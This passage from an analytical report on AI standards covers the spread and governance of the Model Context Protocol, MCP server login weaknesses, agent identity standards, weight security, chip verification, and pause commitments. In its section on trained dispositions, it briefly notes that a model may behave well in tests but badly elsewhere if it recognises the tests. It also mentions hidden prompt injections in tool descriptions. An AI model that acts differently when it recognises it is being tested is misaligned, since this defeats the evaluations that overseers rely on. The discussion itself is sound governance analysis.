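| Security of model weights | No | Through audits | Partly | The developer, who also benefits | Basic precautions |
| Chip-based verification | Partly | Yes, if the method works | For the life of the chip | Chip makers and buyers | Checks, if chip supply is limited |
| Capability thresholds | No | Only with access | No | The developer | Very little |
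| Trained dispositions | No | Poorly | No | The developer | Very little |
| Promises to pause | No | Partly | No | The developer that pauses | Very little |

### How the Model Context Protocol spread

AI agents need a way to reach email accounts, databases and other software. Without a common protocol, each AI company would have to build a separate connection to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets them all use the same connection to a service. The AI application connects to a program called an MCP server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns the list with descriptions, the model chooses a tool, and the server runs it and sends back the result.

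MCP easily passes the interface test. A server that uses its own message format cannot serve applications that expect MCP, and each new MCP server makes the standard more useful to the AI companies that support it. By December 2025, those companies included the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) put monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP connections at over 97 million. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that the figure had passed 400 million by July 2026. These figures greatly overstate the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, but downloads have still grown quickly.

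Anthropic achieved this without a vote in SC 42. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways for products to become compatible: users can converge without a plan, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or use converters between rival formats. MCP spread mostly because other companies followed Anthropic's lead. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had helped set up. The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced 97 new members.

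Anthropic gained influence from this, but control is harder to find. Its competitors can connect their models to the same tools, which a private protocol might have prevented. The most important power over MCP is now the power to revise it. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic promised that the existing governance would continue after the donation, with the project's maintainers in charge. They include engineers from other companies, such as McCaffrey (2026), who wrote *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* as both a Microsoft engineer and a core maintainer.

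The maintainers used this power in July 2026 for the largest revision since the launch. A server no longer has to keep track of each conversation, so companies can spread requests across many machines. The maintainers also promised to give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This gives users time to adapt, but a harmful feature could stay in the protocol for a year after the maintainers decide to remove it.

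MCP has few direct rivals. It mainly connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025, is meant to let agents work with one another. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, and IBM merged a competing protocol into Agent2Agent that summer. MCP and Agent2Agent could come to overlap more, because a company can also offer an agent to others as an MCP tool.

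### Safety inside a popular protocol

An MCP server may have access to a customer's files or bank account, so it matters whether the server checks who is connecting. The first version of MCP did not require a login. In March 2025 the maintainers specified a common login method based on OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Later revisions added more protections. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still describes authorization, the process that decides what a client may access, as "OPTIONAL". Servers that communicate over the web and support authorization "SHOULD" follow the specified method, which in standards language is a strong recommendation.

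*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through security search engines and checked how those servers controlled access.

| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers counted only servers that answered correctly in MCP's message format. All of these servers therefore follow the part of the standard that makes a connection work, but two in five omit the part that protects it. The danger is smaller than the 40 percent suggests, because most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. However, one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names and addresses.

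Having a login did not make a server secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. (They could test only servers that let new clients register automatically, so the result may not hold for the rest.)

Whether a server requires a login may depend more on the company that hosts it than on the text of the standard. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, compared servers on Smithery, a commercial hosting platform, with others from an official directory. Of 56 working servers on Smithery, 53 required a login and the other three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 from the directory, ten required a login and seven were open to anyone. Smithery puts the same login in front of every server it hosts, so developers there get the protection without choosing it. The sample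 is small, and careful developers may prefer Smithery, but the default login is the simplest explanation for such a large gap.

Requiring a login improves a server's access control, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the tool descriptions for hidden prompt injections, unless the platform gives inspectors an account. Sohail could scan only the seven servers that didn't require a login, and found no injections in them.

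The makers of the main AI applications could probably get more servers to require logins than another revision of the standard would. If ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot refused to connect to servers that offered private data without a login, those servers would lose most of their users. The companies could enforce this rule through their directories of approved servers, such as Anthropic's, which lists more than 950. Requiring logins on all servers would go too far, since a public weather service doesn't need to identify its users.

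The July 2026 revision uses this kind of pressure in one small area. An attacker may try to confuse a client about which login service has answered it. To prevent this, the answer can include the service's name. McCaffrey describes checking this name as mandatory, but according to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients must check it only when it is present, so the new rule doesn't protect a service that leaves it out.

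### Agent identity

A login usually shows which account an agent is using, but a bank may also need to know which agent it is, who sent it and what that person allowed it to do. A standard way to provide this information would directly help safety, because investigators could trace the owner of an agent that caused harm, and a service could block that agent without blocking everyone else's.

NIST began working on this in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists several of the basic questions NIST asked, including whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and whether to tie that identity to hardware,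 software or an organisation.

Whether an agent has a fixed or a temporary identity affects both safety and privacy. A fixed identity lets a service recognise an agent that misbehaved last month, but it could also let companies follow everything the agent does for its owner. A new identity for each task makes tracking harder, but investigators then need a trustworthy record of who received each one. Much the same problem arises when networks give phones temporary identities.

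Galluzzo, who helped write the proposal, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that it drew more than 600 formal responses. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that people expect more detailed control over agents than today's identity systems can provide. NIST followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The work is still at an early stage, when a well-prepared participant can influence it most.

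A strong identity standard would most likely spread first in payments. Shops and banks can lose money when an agent buys something its owner never approved, so they have a reason to turn away agents that can't prove their authority. Andrew Shikiar argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that an agent needs a verifiable identity and clear limits on what it may do, and that its owner must be able to withdraw permission at any time. Google and Mastercard have already published competing or overlapping proposals. Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards and would gain from this work, but shops and banks have the same interest.

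An agent's identity is weak evidence of how it will behave. A criminal could register an agent properly and use it for fraud, and an honest owner's agent could damage a system by mistake. An identity standard would help people find someone to hold responsible, but that deters careless owners only if a court, bank or platform acts against them.

### China's agent standards

China has its own series of national standards for connecting agents. People's Daily Overseas Edition reports that the series is meant to give agents that differ in platform, design and industry a common technical specification.

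The Chinese government could make these standards nearly universal in China by requiring them in public contracts. A company there would then gain little from using only MCP, however popular MCP was elsewhere. But a company abroad, such as a software firm in Brazil, would have no strong reason to use the Chinese standards unless its customers or suppliers already did.

A complete split is less likely than with mobile networks, because an agent can support two protocols with some extra software. Converters, Farrell and Simcoe's fourth route, also take fairly little work to build here. But a converter may drop information that only one side uses. If a Chinese agent sent proof of its owner's permission in a field that MCP lacked, a service using MCP would receive the request without the proof. China and the maintainers of MCP would both benefit from agreeing on such fields early, even if they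 never agreed on a single protocol.

### Formats for content, incidents and tests

C2PA's format for recording where content came from has the same split between format and use as MCP. Companies have good reasons to settle on one format, but a platform that hides the record from users doesn't lose the benefits of a shared format.

A common format for incident reports would let regulators combine cases from many companies and notice when the same failure happens twice. Companies and database operators would have good reason to keep the format once they had built software for it. But a company that reports an incident may attract a lawsuit or an investigation, while most of the benefit goes to others who learn from its mistake. Outsiders can check whether a report has all the required parts, but they rarely know about an incident that nobody reported.

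Many countries don't yet have a stable system for receiving incident reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Chinese companies and European universities, assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30 percent of them, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. A common reporting format would be more useful to the other countries if they first decided who must report and to whom.

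Test reports pose a similar problem. A standard can require a developer to state how many attempts a model had, which tools it used and whether its safeguards were on. These facts will still matter when today's tests are obsolete. A regulator can see at once if a report omits one of them, but needs access to the model to check whether what it states is true.

Large buyers can make such reports routine without a new safety law. Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. It spread after a US executive order and later purchasing rules made it a condition of selling to the government. They propose a similar label for AI systems, with measures of bias and energy use and a record of where the training data came from. A supplier that leaves out a required document is almost certain to be caught, because the buyer expects it. False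 entries are harder to detect, so the buyer also needs the right to check some of the entries.

### Weights and chips

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Weight security is unusual among these properties because the developer gets much of the benefit. A theft could give a competitor the results of years of expensive work, so developers would protect weights even without a standard. They may still spend too little, because some of the harm that a criminal or hostile government could do with a stolen model would fall on others.

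Some precautions against the theft of model weights stay useful over time, such as limiting how many people can copy the weights and keeping a record of each copy. A fixed list of technical defences would go out of date much faster, because attackers now have better AI too. An auditor can check the precautions and a hired team can try to break in, but the developer should not publish details that would help a thief. A standard could therefore set a useful minimum, with people who know the latest attacks deciding what more is needed.

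Chip-based verification would use hardware to provide evidence, for example about which program a chip is running. In principle, this could let countries check compliance with an agreement on AI training without seeing each other's secrets. The chip and the inspector's software have to work together, so the method needs an interface standard. Once a chip is in a data centre, its physical design stays the same for years, so design choices, including mistakes, are hard to reverse.

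A company that wants to avoid inspection would rather buy a chip without the verification feature. Verification can become hard to avoid only if few companies make advanced chips and all of them include the feature, or if governments control who may buy chips without it. Power over the chip supply would therefore matter much more than votes on the standard's text. Buyers would also need proof that the feature gives no secret access to the country that designed it, which they could reasonably fear after the NSA's Dual_EC_DRBG.

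### Thresholds, dispositions and pauses

The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment. This is good advice because a developer with a finished product has a strong incentive to decide that the danger is acceptable. But a competitor's model works even if it exceeds the threshold, outsiders need access to test it, and the tests soon become outdated. A committee could standardise how developers describe a threshold, but somebody with the legal power to enforce revisions would have to update the number often to keep it meaningful.

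Trained dispositions are even harder to lock in. Developers try to train models to be honest, to accept correction and to refuse to help with serious crimes. A standard can describe these aims, but a model may behave well in a thousand test conversations and badly in a new kind of situation, especially if it recognises the tests.

Stigler saw the same difficulty in employment contracts. Promises to be "noble, or steadfast in crisis" are so hard to enforce that people either leave them out or act only on flagrant breaches. Regulators could punish flagrant breaches in AI, such as a developer deliberately training its chatbot to lie about the company's products. They would have far more trouble proving that a model was slightly less honest than its developer had promised.

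In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. A Californian law already required large developers to follow their published safety policies, but it let them change a policy if they published the new version and gave a reason. Outsiders could see and criticise the change, but they couldn't make Anthropic keep its original commitment.

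Pausing sets a developer back, and more so if competitors continue. This is the cheating problem from the two-developer example, except that a developer has even more to gain by going ahead alone. A joint pause would avoid that imbalance, but each developer would need evidence that the others had stopped training. An international standard could specify what evidence to provide, but it could not make a developer provide it.

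The strongest reason for hope is that developers might come to believe that going ahead would be dangerous for them too. Suppose the risk of a disaster reduces the value of skipping the tests alone from 5 to 2. Each developer would then prefer to run the tests if it knew the other would, since 3 is more than 2, but would still skip them if it expected the other to skip, since 1 is more than 0. Good information about what rivals are doing could then be enough to get both to run the tests, without heavy penalties. How much a standard can do for a pause therefore depends partly on how dangerous developers believe going ahead would be, which they disagree about.

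### Military systems

Most civil rules and standards for AI do not cover military systems. The EU's AI Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. If a company also sells the same system to hospitals, it must comply with the Act for those sales. The World Internet Conference calls military AI an important part of safety governance but leaves it out of its report.

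Armed forces adopt civil standards when these help them buy cheaper equipment or share information with allies. They have much less reason to let a rival check how an autonomous weapon chooses targets or how capable a secret model is. Even a successful civil standard would therefore leave out some of the systems that could do the most damage. Governments would need a treaty or their own military rules to cover those systems, and cheating on a treaty would be hard to detect for the same reason.

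### Can lock-in preserve a bad rule?

The calculation at the start of this section showed users staying with the worse standard, which should worry anyone who wants to lock in safety. Payment cards are an example. Shikiar notes that magnetic stripes gave no security to individual transactions, yet the United States moved to chip cards years after the rest of the world. Shops, banks and card networks had all built their systems around the stripe. An early standard for agents could be just as hard to replace. MCP's first version did not require a login, which suggests that designers in a hurry may overlook such protections.

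This is a good reason not to put detailed safety limits into an interface that everyone will depend on. It is a weaker objection to standardising the fields in an incident report, where a mistake does less harm and a later version can add what is missing. Designers can also include a version number, set a review date and let old and new versions run together for a while.

Large users can break a lock-in if they move together. In the example above, leaving is worthwhile once more than 40 percent of users have moved, so a group slightly larger than that could get the rest to follow. Card networks did something similar in the United States in 2015, when they made the shop or bank that had not adopted chips pay for certain kinds of fraud. A few large AI companies could probably do the same for agents, but that power would also let them push through a change that suited only themselves.

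### Do shared words shape norms?

The four tests may also miss a standard's influence on vocabulary. Engineers often take their terms for what they measure from whichever standard is at hand, even if nobody enforces it. Wasi and colleagues want AI standards to provide a shared language for risk across countries, and such a language could affect which risks people notice.

For example, a company that adopts the American definition of a "control incident" will leave attacks that use hidden instructions out of its incident total. Directors who watch that total may then spend less on preventing these attacks, even though no rule requires them to.

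This influence gives safety experts a good reason to take part in dull work on definitions, but it is weaker than control. A company that dislikes a definition can use a different one in its own records, and the EU wrote its own definition of risk into the AI Act when ISO's did not fit. Shared definitions probably most affect organisations that have not yet formed a view. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing which incidents companies investigate before and after they adopt a common definition, if the companies would open their records.
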